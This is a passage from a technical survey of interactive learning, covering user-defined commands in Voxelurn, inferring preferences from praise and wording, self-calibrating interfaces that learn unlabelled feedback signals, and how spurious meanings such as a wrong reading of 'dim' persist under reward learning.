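Picking from a list is practical only while the list is short. SHRDLURN players could find any action they needed within the first 125 entries. SHRDLURN's successor, Voxelurn, lets people build in three dimensions. With ten colours, even a box of 3 × 3 × 4 cells, just big enough for a small palm tree, allows 10^36 results. In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) therefore let users explain a new command with commands the system already understood.

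Voxelurn starts with a small programming language that users can always fall back on. When it cannot interpret a command, or the user rejects all its interpretations, it prompts the user for a definition. For example, a user can define "add palm tree" as "brown trunk height 3", "go to top of tree" and "add leaves here". Each of those is defined in turn, down to basic instructions such as "repeat 3 [add brown top]". Unlike a user's selection in SHRDLURN, a definition specifies how to reach the result.

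The system must still work out which other commands a definition covers. When a user defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]", Voxelurn makes a rule with blanks for the colour, direction and number, so that "add blue left times 5" also works. Badly chosen blanks can produce wrong results. For example, a user might define "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red". If a single blank replaced all of "add red left", then "add blue left and here" would place a blue block and then a red one. Voxelurn chooses the blanks that its current model scores highest, and a rule that often generalises badly should lose weight as users reject its results. It also keeps a more cautious rule that puts blanks only in place of colours, numbers and directions.

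Users cannot redefine the starting language. When the designers previously allowed this, "red" came to mean many different colours, which made everything built on it ambiguous too.

Over three days, 42 people built whatever they liked while teaching Voxelurn one shared language. They wrote 2,495 definitions, from which the system derived 2,817 rules. Of the last 10,000 accepted commands, 85.9% used language that users had taught. Some of this language was shorthand, such as "l" for "select left", and some named whole objects, as in "add green monster". Other definitions failed to generalise. For example, one user defined "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here" with steps that did not contain matching values, so the system could not identify which parts to vary.

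The results are good evidence that motivated people can extend a command language together. However, participants first had to qualify by reproducing a model in the starting language, and they could earn bonuses when others used their definitions. The system also worked only in a world of coloured blocks. *ANPL* (2023) later applied interactive programming to unrestricted natural language and the general-purpose programming language Python.

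### Preferences in the wording of feedback

An assistant can learn what to do from a definition of "dim", but not what the user likes about a darker room. People often reveal such preferences in passing. Someone who finds a cleaning robot charging in the wrong place might say "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", which applies to every future visit the robot makes to the kitchen.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a learner that accepts remarks in any form. It measures how positive a remark sounds and works out which features of the task the remark concerns. It then assumes that

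ζ ≈ f · w

where ζ is the sentiment, f says how much the remark concerns each feature, and w holds the value the user places on each feature. Bayesian linear regression recovers w from a series of remarks, much as one could recover the prices of individual groceries from several receipts.

The features a remark refers to depend on its type. In a game about collecting coloured shapes, "keep it up excellent" refers to whatever the learner has just collected. "Top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner, and "the light-blue squares are high valued" refers to light-blue squares wherever they are.

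This makes it possible to calculate how much more information a description conveys than praise does. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 for every feature and a standard deviation of 5. The remark about light-blue squares has a sentiment of +13, which raises their estimated value to about 12.7 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.7. If the user says "keep it up excellent", at +17, after two different objects are collected, both estimates rise to about 16.3, but each keeps a standard deviation of 3.6 because the praise doesn't identify which object earned it.

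To see what people say when nobody restricts them, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs play the collecting game. The learner steered a robot for eight seconds without knowing what the objects were worth. The teacher, who did know, then sent chat messages. Over ten rounds, 63% of the exchanges contained praise or criticism, 34% contained descriptions, and only 6% contained statements of what the learner should have done. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

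Another 148 people then taught one of three artificial learners. The scores below are percentages of the best possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the human games | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner is the literal one with two extra rules. If a teacher names something without judging it, as in "pink circles", the learner takes this as approval. It also lowers its estimate of any feature the teacher leaves out, on the assumption that a helpful teacher mentions what matters. These rules brought it close to human performance, even though the human learners could see their scores and the artificial ones could not. But both learners without a neural network relied on hand-written lists of words for the game's shapes and colours, and an assistant in a home would need far longer lists.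 The second rule would also mislead an assistant if the user just hadn't mentioned something yet.

### Preferences in the wording of a command

Commands give away preferences too. A traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight", when the same flight is also the most expensive on offer, probably cares about the airline. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model a speaker who has two aims, to get the right action now and to convey what they like in general:

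P(u | θ) = α · P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

Here u is the command and θ is the user's preferences. P_action is the probability of the command if the user only wants to point out the best available option, and P_reward is its probability if the user is describing their preferences. The weight α measures how much the user is thinking only of the present choice.

The same formula can separate the two meanings of "dim" while the user is still at the desk. "The desk lamp" and "the lamp by me" refer to the same lamp there, so P_action is 0.5 for each phrase. Suppose a user describing a general wish would say "the lamp by me" 80% of the time if they meant the nearest lamp and 20% of the time if they meant the desk lamp. With α at 0.5, the probability of the phrase is 0.65 under the first meaning and 0.35 under the second. Hearing it once raises the probability of the "nearest lamp"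 meaning from 0.2 to 0.32, whereas praise at the desk could not raise it however often the user gave it.

Lin and colleagues tested the model on a flight-booking game between two people. The traveller had hidden preferences about eight features, such as price, number of stops and airline. In each round, the traveller described the best of three flights. From the second round on, the assistant could choose before getting a description, gaining 25 points for a right choice and losing 100 for a wrong one. The game produced 2,568 messages. The model read them and then had to choose the traveller's favourite from new sets of three flights. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

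| Evidence used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only the flight the message singles out | 52.8% |
| Only what the message says about preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Knowing three of the eight preferences exactly, and nothing about the rest, would give 60.2%. Wording helped most in the early rounds, because travellers mentioned their strongest preferences first and then kept repeating them. The flights they asked for kept providing new information about the other features. Using both sources was only slightly better than using wording alone. The test used the 91 games in which the human players communicated best, so ordinary messages might give lower figures.

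Later research has used similar flight tasks to test whether language models can infer a user's preferences from the flights they choose, without any wording. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the mistaken ones it makes while still uncertain. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared such a model with one trained on the flights the user wanted. The model trained to copy the ideal assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, and the model trained on the user's preferred flights agreed with it 69% of the time. The untrained model was close to chance.

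That measure favours the model trained on the ideal assistant's answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran a more informative test by transferring the first model's internal estimates of the user's preferences into the second. The second model's recommendations improved, but not to the first model's level. Training on uncertain guesses therefore seems to have given the first model better estimates of what the user wants, as well as a habit of imitating the assistant.

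### Whether the user means now or in general

Lin and colleagues fixed α at 0.5 for every message, but some messages are about the present choice and others state a lasting preference. If the model had relied on the right source of evidence for each message, it would have chosen correctly 62.9% of the time.

The form of a message offers a clue. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which state the value of a feature. Their speaker chooses between them according to how long the listener will have to manage alone:

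U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

H is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the message. U_present is the reward the message brings in the current choice, and U_future is the average reward it brings in choices the speaker cannot foresee. When H is 1, only U_present counts, so an instruction works best. As H grows, descriptions become more useful because they also apply to new situations.

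In the experiment, 99 people acted as mushroom guides, each advising 28 tourists. The guide saw the three mushrooms in front of the tourist and knew whether the tourist would go on to visit zero, one or three unknown patches. The guide then gave either an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description, which stated the value of a colour or pattern. Nearly all the guides used both. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit no further patches and descriptions when the tourist would visit more.

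Sumers and colleagues then gave the 2,772 messages to several artificial listeners. Each listener made 25 further choices while also learning from experience. The table shows its regret, which is how much less reward it got over those choices than if it had always chosen the best mushroom.

| Listener | Reward per new patch | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes messages literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
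| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H from the message | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring H worked about as well as knowing it. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking of the present, so the listener draws only cautious conclusions about other situations, whereas a description suggests that the listener can generalise more widely. In the same group's earlier simulations, described in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a listener that wrongly assumed speakers cared about more than the present overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener. With real guides, listeners using either fixed assumption still beat the literal listener on average, but the averages combine short and long visits and could hide the same error on the short ones.

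The guides also departed from the theory by regularly giving true values, even when exaggerating would have earned the tourist more. In theory, a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward should sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. A listener that assumed speakers were honest in this way could draw stronger conclusions from their descriptions.

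Guides chose messages from menus, and the listeners knew in advance what every message meant. An assistant still learning the word "dim" would have to infer from a single short command both what the word means and how long the user wants it to apply.

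## Learning when the feedback signals are also unknown

The assistant in the study does not know what "dim" means, but so far it has always recognised praise. A new user might show approval with a grunt, a gesture or a word the assistant has never heard. The assistant must then understand the feedback to learn the task, but to learn what the feedback means, it must know which of its actions were right, and that depends on the task. Grizou (2019), in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, compares this to learning chess from a French speaker without knowing either chess or French.

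Designers usually avoid the problem with a calibration session. They give the machine the task in advance, so it can store each of the user's reactions with the correct label. For a brain-computer interface that records reactions through scalp electrodes, calibration takes 30 to 40 minutes, during which the user can't control anything.

### Labelling the signals as each task would

In 2014, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues showed in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* how a machine could do without a calibration session. Their system starts with a list of candidate tasks. It assumes that every signal means either "correct" or "incorrect", but it isn't told which signals mean which. Each candidate task implies which of the system's past actions were correct, and therefore how the past signals should be labeled. Under the true task, similar signals mostly get the same label. Under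 a wrong task, some labels are wrong, so similar signals end up with different ones. The system gives the most weight to the task whose labels fit the signals most consistently.

To measure consistency, the system trains a separate classifier for each task and tests how well it predicts each signal from all the others:

P(signals | task) ≈ Π_i Σ_c Σ_l p(e_i | c, θ₋ᵢ) · p(c | l, θ₋ᵢ) · p(l | s_i, a_i, task)

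Here e_i is the signal that followed action a_i in situation s_i, and θ₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every signal except e_i. The last factor is the probability that the user meant label l if this were the task. The experiments set it to 0.9 for the label the task calls for and 0.1 for the other, to allow for user mistakes. The middle factor is the probability that the classifier turns label l into label c, so it gives less weight to a classifier that often confuses the two. The first factor is the probability of the signal given label c.

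Leaving the signal under test out of the training data matters because a flexible classifier can fit almost any labels it was trained on. Grizou and colleagues had also tried a score based only on how widely the signals spread within each label, but it was not enough to find the right task when the two kinds of signal overlapped.

The system accepts a task once its share of the score exceeds 0.9 in a pairwise comparison with each alternative. It then treats that task's labels as correct and uses them to interpret signals about the next task, which it can usually identify faster. If it accepts the wrong task, however, it also uses the wrong labels to interpret later signals.

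### The T-shaped world

Grizou and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent in a T-shaped corridor. The user wants it to reach the left end of the crossbar, but the agent knows only that the goal is one of the two ends. After each move, the user sends a signal. Suppose the user says "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, as in Grizou's example of a robot that learns from speech.

| Move | User says | Label if the goal is the left end | Label if the goal is the right end |
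|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the crossbar | "dog" | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right along the crossbar | "cat" | Incorrect | Correct |
| Up the trunk | "dog" | Correct | Correct |
| Down the trunk | "cat" | Incorrect | Incorrect |

If the agent moves only left and right, two opposite interpretations fit the feedback. Either the goal is on the left and "dog" means correct, or the goal is on the right and "dog" means incorrect. More moves along the crossbar would not show which is true. If the agent moves only up and down, it learns that "dog" means correct, but it still can't tell which end the user wants because both goals predict the same responses.

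Once the agent has made all four moves, the reading with the goal on the right becomes inconsistent, because "dog" would have to mean incorrect after a move to the left and correct after a move up. A simplified score for each reading ignores mistakes by the user and the classifier, and starts each label with one imaginary example of each word so that no probability is zero. After one move of each kind, the left-end reading predicts every left-out word with probability 2/3, and the right-end reading with probability 1/3. The left-end reading therefore scores 2⁴ = 16 times higher, which gives it a share of 16/17, or about 0.94, just enough to pass the threshold.

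The two meanings of "dim" have the same structure. When the user is on the sofa, the meanings differ for both lamps, so an assistant that did not understand the user's reactions and only ever heard "dim" from there could not tell which meaning was right, as on the crossbar. When the user is at the desk, the meanings agree, so praise given there can't separate them, but it can teach the assistant what praise sounds like.

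### Planning for both kinds of uncertainty

An agent that understands the feedback can look for actions on which the candidate tasks disagree. In the T, it would stay on the crossbar, where an agent that doesn't understand the feedback learns nothing about the goal. Looking only for actions on which the tasks agree fails too, because larger worlds may have none. For example, a 5×5 grid in which every cell is a possible goal has no action that all 25 tasks label the same way, since even standing still is correct if the agent is at the goal.

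Grizou and colleagues therefore compare the signals the user would be expected to give under each possible goal. After a run of left and right moves, the predicted word for another move to the left is "dog" under both goals, so the move is useless, even though the word would mean something different under each. A move down the trunk is useful because the user would disapprove under either goal, but the predicted word is "cat" under one and "dog" under the other. After a run of moves in the trunk, the crossbar becomes the useful place to move because the predicted words now differ there.

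Calculating these differences exactly takes too much computation, so the system samples 20 signals from its own history. For each possible action, it calculates how probable each of those signals would be under each task and measures how much the probabilities vary across tasks, giving more weight to the likelier tasks. It then plans a route towards the actions with the most variation. If the meaning of the signals is already clear, the measure reduces to ordinary uncertainty about the task.

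### Results on artificial and brain signals

In the main simulations, an agent on the 5×5 grid could move in four directions or stay put, and a simulated user judged each action. The signals were either artificial, described by 2 to 30 numbers each, or recordings of brain activity from an earlier study in which people watched a device move towards or away from a target. Grizou and colleagues graded each set of signals by its separability, which is the accuracy an ordinary classifier reaches when trained on correctly labelled examples, where guessing would score 50%.

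How the agent chose its actions mattered a great deal. An agent that always followed the task it thought most likely could rarely tell the candidate tasks apart. Planning for uncertainty about the task alone did worse than planning for uncertainty about both the task and the signals. Random movement did surprisingly well, because on an open grid it soon produces both kinds of evidence. Grizou also reports that acting greedily half the time and randomly the other half worked well. Planning would probably have a larger advantage in a maze, where random movement covers less ground.

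With artificial signals, learning time depended much more on the signals' separability than on the number of measurements per signal. When separability was below 60%, the system could not identify a task with confidence within 500 steps. When it was above 90%, the system completed more than 30 tasks on average in that time. The first task the system identified was wrong only nine times across all these simulations.

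On the brain recordings, the self-calibrating system always identified the first task correctly. Systems calibrated for 200, 300 or 400 steps were right 23% to 50% of the time with the noisiest signals and 73% to 76% with the cleanest. In one run with signals of about 80% separability, the self-calibrating system finished its first task at step 85 and its second at step 134, before a 400-step calibration would have ended.

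The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the calibrated systems never updated their classifiers after calibration. Over 500 steps, a system with a 200-step calibration completed about as many tasks correctly as the self-calibrating one, but it made many more mistakes. The self-calibrating system's main advantage is therefore that it waits until it has enough evidence, whereas a fixed calibration session may end too soon. Grizou reports on the same project page that eight people who controlled the system live in later experiments could use it without calibrating it first.

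### What the method takes for granted

The list of tasks has to be finite and include the one the user wants. If the right task is missing, the score still ranks the others, and the acceptance rule cannot detect that all of them fit badly because it only compares tasks with each other. On a grid, the winner might be a cell next to the right one, because the routes to neighbouring cells are nearly the same and most of the labels match. In a home, a user whose meaning is not on the list could teach the assistant both a wrong task and a slightly wrong idea of what praise sounds like. The list also must not contain two tasks that disagree about every available action, as reaching the two ends of a T would if the T had no trunk.

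The user must also be consistent, which means aiming at one task, using similar signals for similar judgements, and judging actions by the standard the system expects. The last condition is hard to meet. People who praise a learner for improving, or reward an empty bowl as a hint to use it next, are giving their usual signal for a correct action after one that is incorrect for the true task. The method can tolerate a few such cases as user errors, but frequent ones make the true task harder to distinguish from the other candidates. If a user responded at random, the system could not identify the task, because no task would make the signals consistent.

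Finally, the method assumes that signals keep their meaning, which the 2014 simulations could not test because they used only recorded brain data. Grizou and colleagues note that people may change how they speak to a robot if they think it isn't understanding them, and that brain signals change with the length of the session and the number of errors the machine makes. Users who stop responding once the assistant improves would cause the same problem. The problem is smaller for I-SABL, which starts with the meanings of reward and punishment and has to learn only what silence means.

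### Using a known reward to learn unknown instructions

A system can avoid this circularity if it understands at least one kind of feedback. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) presents TICS, a robot controller built on this principle. The teacher can point or raise a hand to tell the robot what to do next, but the robot doesn't know which gesture stands for which action. It learns the task from a reward function written in advance, from the teacher's approval and disapproval, or from both. The teacher nods to approve and shakes their head to disapprove, and the meanings of these signals are set by convention.

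TICS has four parts. One learns which action is best in each situation, and another records which gesture the teacher has used there. A third keeps a probability for each action a gesture might mean. When feedback raises or lowers the robot's preference for an action in a situation, TICS makes the same adjustment to the probability that the teacher's gesture there means that action. The fourth part chooses between what the robot has learned about the situation and what it has learned about the gesture, using whichever favors one action more clearly.

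The robot benefits from sharing feedback across situations in which the teacher makes the same gesture. If the teacher points left in fifty situations, feedback in any one of them helps the robot interpret the gesture in the other forty-nine. The larger version of the robot's sorting task had 864 situations and nine actions, or 7,776 combinations to evaluate. With one gesture per action, the robot needs to learn only 81 pairings of gesture and action, and which gesture belongs to each of the 864 situations.

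Najar and colleagues measured how many steps it took for 99% of simulated training sessions to succeed. The table shows the results as they increased the share of wrong feedback.

| Share of feedback that is wrong | Sorting, feedback only | Sorting, with gestures | Maze, feedback only | Maze, with gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 503 | 103 | 393 | 39 |
| 10% | 892 | 142 | 871 | 47 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 643 | 5,681 | 135 |
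| 50% | Failed | Failed | Failed | 997 of 1,000 sessions failed |

The breakdown at 50% is unavoidable, because yes-or-no feedback that is wrong half the time contains no information. Adding the predefined reward function helped little, because the misleading feedback was so frequent that it outweighed the reward. Failures still occurred in 980 of 1,000 sorting sessions and 809 of 1,000 maze sessions.

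The robot could also learn wrong meanings for gestures. Some positions in the maze had two equally good moves. When the robot learned from the reward function alone, it sometimes settled on one move while the teacher was pointing to the other, and so associated the gesture with the wrong action. When the teacher gestured in only half the positions, these errors made learning slower than with no gestures, at about 67,000 steps instead of 25,000. The problem disappeared in a simplified maze where every position had one best move, and also when the teacher gave feedback that could correct the robot.

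On a real robot, gestures cut the average training time for the larger sorting task from 67 minutes to 31. But the only teacher was the paper's first author, and a screen on the robot's head showed which gesture the robot had recorded for the current situation, so ordinary users would probably do less well.

TICS is more flexible than the 2014 method of Grizou and colleagues because it doesn't need a list of candidate tasks, but it assumes that a nod means yes and a shake means no. If a teacher used them the other way round, TICS would learn to do the opposite of what the teacher wanted, whereas the 2014 method could work out the reversed meaning from the pattern of signals.

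### Ruling out the reversed reading

In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) tried to do without either the list of tasks or the known reward. Their examples include a smart speaker that must learn how a particular user shows pleasure or annoyance. In each round, the learner sees a situation, acts and receives a feedback signal y, but does not see the actual reward r, which is 0 or 1. It must learn both a policy π and a decoder ψ that estimates the reward from the feedback.

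Searching for the policy and decoder that give the highest decoded reward would not work, because a decoder that treated every signal as praise would always win. The learner instead looks for the largest improvement over a policy that is known to be bad, such as acting at random. If the feedback depends only on the hidden reward, this improvement equals

(V(π) − V(π_bad)) · Δψ

V is the average true reward of a policy. Δψ is the decoder's average output after a success minus its average output after a failure, so it is 1 for a perfect decoder and −1 for a perfectly reversed one.

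The reversed reading from the T-shaped world also arises here. A policy that is always wrong makes the first factor negative and a reversed decoder makes the second negative, so the product is positive. The correct and reversed readings still score differently if each situation has only one right action and a random choice usually misses it.

| Number of actions | Random choice is right | Score of the true reading | Score of the reversed reading |
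|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Xie and colleagues therefore assume that a random action is wrong more often than right. This assumption cannot hold with only two actions. An assistant that chose only between the desk lamp and the floor lamp could learn to pick the wrong lamp every time and mistake the user's complaints for praise. If it could also leave both lamps alone, which is always wrong after "dim", it would learn to interpret the feedback correctly.

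Xie and colleagues tested a learner that had to name a handwritten digit. Its only feedback was a picture of a handwritten 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and it wasn't told what either picture meant. After 60,000 examples it named 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a learner that saw the reward directly. Sorting the feedback pictures into groups would have been enough here, but they proved that this isn't always enough. They described ten worlds, each with a different digit for success, where success produces a picture of that digit and failure produces a picture of any of the other nine. Under random actions, all ten worlds produce the same mixture of pictures, so the learner has to track which actions led to which pictures.

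The assumption that feedback depends only on success is also restrictive, since a user's response often reflects what the assistant did. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) relaxed this assumption by learning a separate decoder for each action. They tested the method on simulated brain scans of a person who imagines a 7, 8 or 9 and then sees the computer's guess. The scan mixes the response to the displayed digit with the judgement of whether it matches. The 2021 method's accuracy was at chance level, about 33%, while the new method's was 89% with little noise and 64% with the most.

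The new method still needed outside knowledge to decide which signals each decoder should label "right" and which "wrong". Any world has a mirror image in which every right action is wrong and the signals have swapped meanings, and the learner cannot tell the two apart through interaction alone. For each action, it therefore needs a policy that it knows in advance to be mostly right or mostly wrong.

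Later versions allow for users who express the same satisfaction differently. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) introduced a reward estimate that is too low for most policies but close to correct for the best one, so maximising it doesn't favour bad policies. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to exchanges with several steps, such as a conversation in which the user reacts only to the final answer.

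This work also clarifies why a low success rate helps. Suppose the learner tries ten actions equally often, and only one is right. A signal of success then identifies the action with certainty, while a signal of failure leaves nine actions equally likely. The learner can take the signal that singles out one action as approval. With two actions, each signal singles out one of them, so the learner can't use this difference to tell which signal means approval. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the success rates of all the actions in a situation to add up to less than half the number of actions.

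They make an exception for situations in which every action is equally good or bad, as when a chatbot is stuck giving "I don't know" answers. The assistant can't work out what the feedback means in these situations, so the designer has to specify their value.

The requirement suits a search among many options better than it suits the behaviour of a competent assistant. If most of an assistant's reasonable actions would please the user, complaints are rarer than praise, and the learner could mistake them for praise. These methods can also be slow. In its interactive test, the 2021 learner began with 4,000 random actions, more than most users would tolerate.

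### Interfaces that learn the user's buttons

Grizou's later work returned to short lists of possible intentions. *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) is a puzzle in which people watch someone enter a code using buttons with no fixed meaning and try to work out the code. *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (2022) lets readers try the idea with buttons, then points on a map, sketches and finally spoken words.

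The most thoroughly tested version is a keypad. *IFTT-PIN* (McConkey, Ayranci and colleagues, 2024) shows the user ten digits, some yellow and some grey, and nine black buttons. The user privately decides which buttons mean yellow and which mean grey, choosing from 510 possible patterns, and then presses a button to report the colour of the digit they want. The digits' colours change after every press. The system rules out any digit that would require the same button to have meant both yellow and grey.

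Suppose the user wants 1 and presses the top left button twice, both times when 1 is yellow. If 7 was yellow the first time and grey the second, the system can eliminate 7. If 7 was grey both times, it remains possible, because the button could mean grey instead of yellow. To eliminate 7, the system needs one press of the button when the two digits are the same color and another when they differ, much as the agent in the T needed both the trunk and the crossbar. Under the rule as described, a single mistaken press can also eliminate the digit the user wants.

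In a study with 24 people, entering digits was about 1.4 times slower than with a similar keypad whose two buttons had fixed colours. People who watched videos of someone entering a PIN decoded the digits about 8.5 times more slowly. Users were significantly faster when they returned 21 days later, so people can learn to use an interface with no labels. However, all the participants were aged 18 to 24 and had watched a video explaining how the keypad worked.

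McConkey and colleagues chose PIN entry mainly because it lets people experience self-calibration. They think the best application of self-calibration has yet to be invented. Grizou (2023), in *Aiming for internal consistency, the 4th pillar of interactive learning*, also described this part of the field as not yet fully explored.

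## How a wrong meaning persists and is reinforced

An assistant can interpret all of a user's praise correctly and still learn the wrong meaning of a command. At the desk, the spurious meaning of "dim" gives the same result as the right one, so praise there supports both. If the spurious meaning becomes more probable than the right one, ordinary learning from reward tends to keep it more probable. It can then become an entrenched meaning, to which the learner assigns such a high probability that the learner rarely tries or strengthens the alternatives.

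### Right results from wrong meanings

Such coincidences are far more common than an example with two lamps suggests. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) describes a system trained to turn commands into small programs that change a simple scene. One command was to move a man in a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program looks for the yellow hat and the blue shirt. A spurious program moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1, which in that scene moves the same man to the same place. The training data showed only the resulting scene, and on average at least 1,600 programs per example produced it. Almost none of them matched what the command meant. There are so many because a program can pick out a person by hat, shirt or position, and each action multiplies the possible combinations.

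A spurious program also affects later commands. If the system strengthens this one, it learns to connect "yellow hat" with red shirts.

SHRDLURN, the block game, produced a similar case when players referred to stacks by number, although the computer could not represent stack numbers. After commands such as "rem blk pos 4" and "rem blk pos 1", the computer could take "pos" to mean the rightmost stack and the pair "pos 1" to mean the leftmost. *Learning Language Games through Interaction* notes that this works as long as the player refers only to the two ends. It doesn't describe a game in which this interpretation failed, but a request for a stack in the middle would have exposed the error.

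Rewarding wrong behaviour seems to do more harm than failing to reward correct behaviour. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that followed written instructions in three games. A model rewarded the agents by comparing their behaviour with the instructions. Training scores fell further when the model rewarded behaviour that had not fulfilled the instruction than when it failed to reward behaviour that had. A user makes the first kind of error by praising an assistant that chose the right lamp but misunderstood the command, though the result may not hold for human praise because the rewards in the study came from software.

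### What the learner tries and what it credits

A learner usually explores by trying programs to which it already assigns high probability. If the correct program starts with a low probability, the learner rarely finds it and so rarely raises its probability. The spurious programs it does find gain probability, which makes the learner even more likely to find them again.

Spurious programs also tend to be more probable than correct ones before learning begins. Guu and colleagues point out that a system that picks each piece of a program at random will produce short programs far more often than long ones. In their illustration, a short spurious program starts out about 100 times as probable as the longer correct one.

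The standard updates credit each successful program in proportion to its current probability, so even perfect exploration wouldn't solve the problem. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one and both earn the same reward, about 99% of the update strengthens the spurious program and 1% the correct one. Raising the learning rate doesn't help the correct program catch up because it enlarges both steps, and it can also make training unstable.

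### How slowly reward corrects "dim"

Suppose the user spends nine evenings out of ten at the desk and the tenth on the sofa. "Desk lamp" then gives the right result on 90% of evenings, and "nearest lamp" always does. The assistant has a softmax policy with one score per meaning and receives a reward of 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. To leave luck out of the calculation, let it apply the exact gradient, the average of the REINFORCE update over all the picks it might make and all the evenings it might face. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, write this update in a simple form. With a step size of 1, it is

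change in a meaning's score = π(meaning) × (its success rate − average success rate)

The average success rate weights each meaning by the probability that the policy picks it. When the probability of "desk lamp" is 99%, the average is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901. The push towards "nearest lamp" is its probability times the gap between its success rate and this average, which is 0.01 × (1 − 0.901), or about 0.001.

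| Belief in "desk lamp" | Push towards "nearest lamp" | Updates until both are equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.009 | About 67 |
| 99% | 0.001 | About 540 |
| 99.9% | 0.0001 | About 5,070 |

At one update per evening, a 99% belief in the wrong meaning would take about a year and a half to fall to 50%. The belief, p, changes at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]², so learning at 99% is about 640 times slower than at 50%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same expression for a method now used to train language models with noisy rewards. As long as good answers score higher on average than bad ones, the bad ones lose probability, but very slowly when they hold nearly all the probability.

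In a real household, the assistant makes only one pick per evening, so luck affects what it learns. When it chooses "desk lamp" 99% of the time, each praised "desk lamp" pick raises that meaning's score by only 0.01, while a praised "nearest lamp" pick raises the score for "nearest lamp" by 0.99. Over 100 evenings, the assistant can expect about 89 of the small increases and one large one, which almost cancel out. But there is a better than one-in-three chance that it never picks "nearest lamp" in that time, and then the wrong meaning, "desk lamp", ends up stronger than before. Subtracting the average reward from each reward reduces the effect of luck, but the average change in the scores stays just as small.

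If the user never leaves the desk, acting on either meaning succeeds every time. Each meaning's success rate then equals the average, so reward does not shift the assistant's belief, however strong or weak it is, and the assistant cannot learn from reward which meaning is wrong.

A third, worse meaning can reinforce the wrong one. Suppose "turn everything off" succeeds on one evening in ten, and the policy gives 98% probability to "desk lamp" and 1% to each of the others. "Turn everything off" lowers the average success rate to 0.893, just below the rate for "desk lamp". The score for "desk lamp" now rises by 0.0069 per update, more than six times as fast as the score for "nearest lamp". With these success rates, the score for "nearest lamp" rises faster than the score for "desk lamp" only once "nearest lamp" is about four times as probable as "turn everything off".

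Mei and Osband ran the exact gradient on three options with the same rewards, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting with 94% of the probability on the worst. The policy moved towards the second-best option and took more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) had earlier found a starting point from which the policy stayed near a wrong choice for about 8 million iterations. Theory guarantees that this kind of learner eventually reaches the best option, but that can take too long for someone who wants an assistant to dim the right lamp.

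The 2026 study's remedy gives less weight to options that do worse than average, especially rare ones, and more to rare options that do better. In its strictest form it ignores every option that does worse than average. The time a learner near a wrong choice needs to escape it then grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the right option. The proof covers learners with a separate score for each option. Mei and Osband also built a counterexample in which situations share parameters and the method settles on a poor policy. But a small neural network with shared parameters recovered faster with their method than without it. The method also depends on some difference in success between options, so it would not help a user who never leaves the desk.

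### Training on the learner's own guesses

Some learners train on their own conclusions. The agent of MacGlashan and colleagues, for example, retrained its word model on its final probabilities. Test-time reinforcement learning is a more extreme version, in which a language model trains on questions without known answers. The model answers each question many times, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it.

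When the most common answer is wrong, training penalizes correct attempts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the wrong answer then becomes more common, wins the next vote by a larger margin and becomes harder to correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this effect in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on competition mathematics. The model's most common answers were almost all wrong from the start. During training, the share of attempts that agreed with them approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

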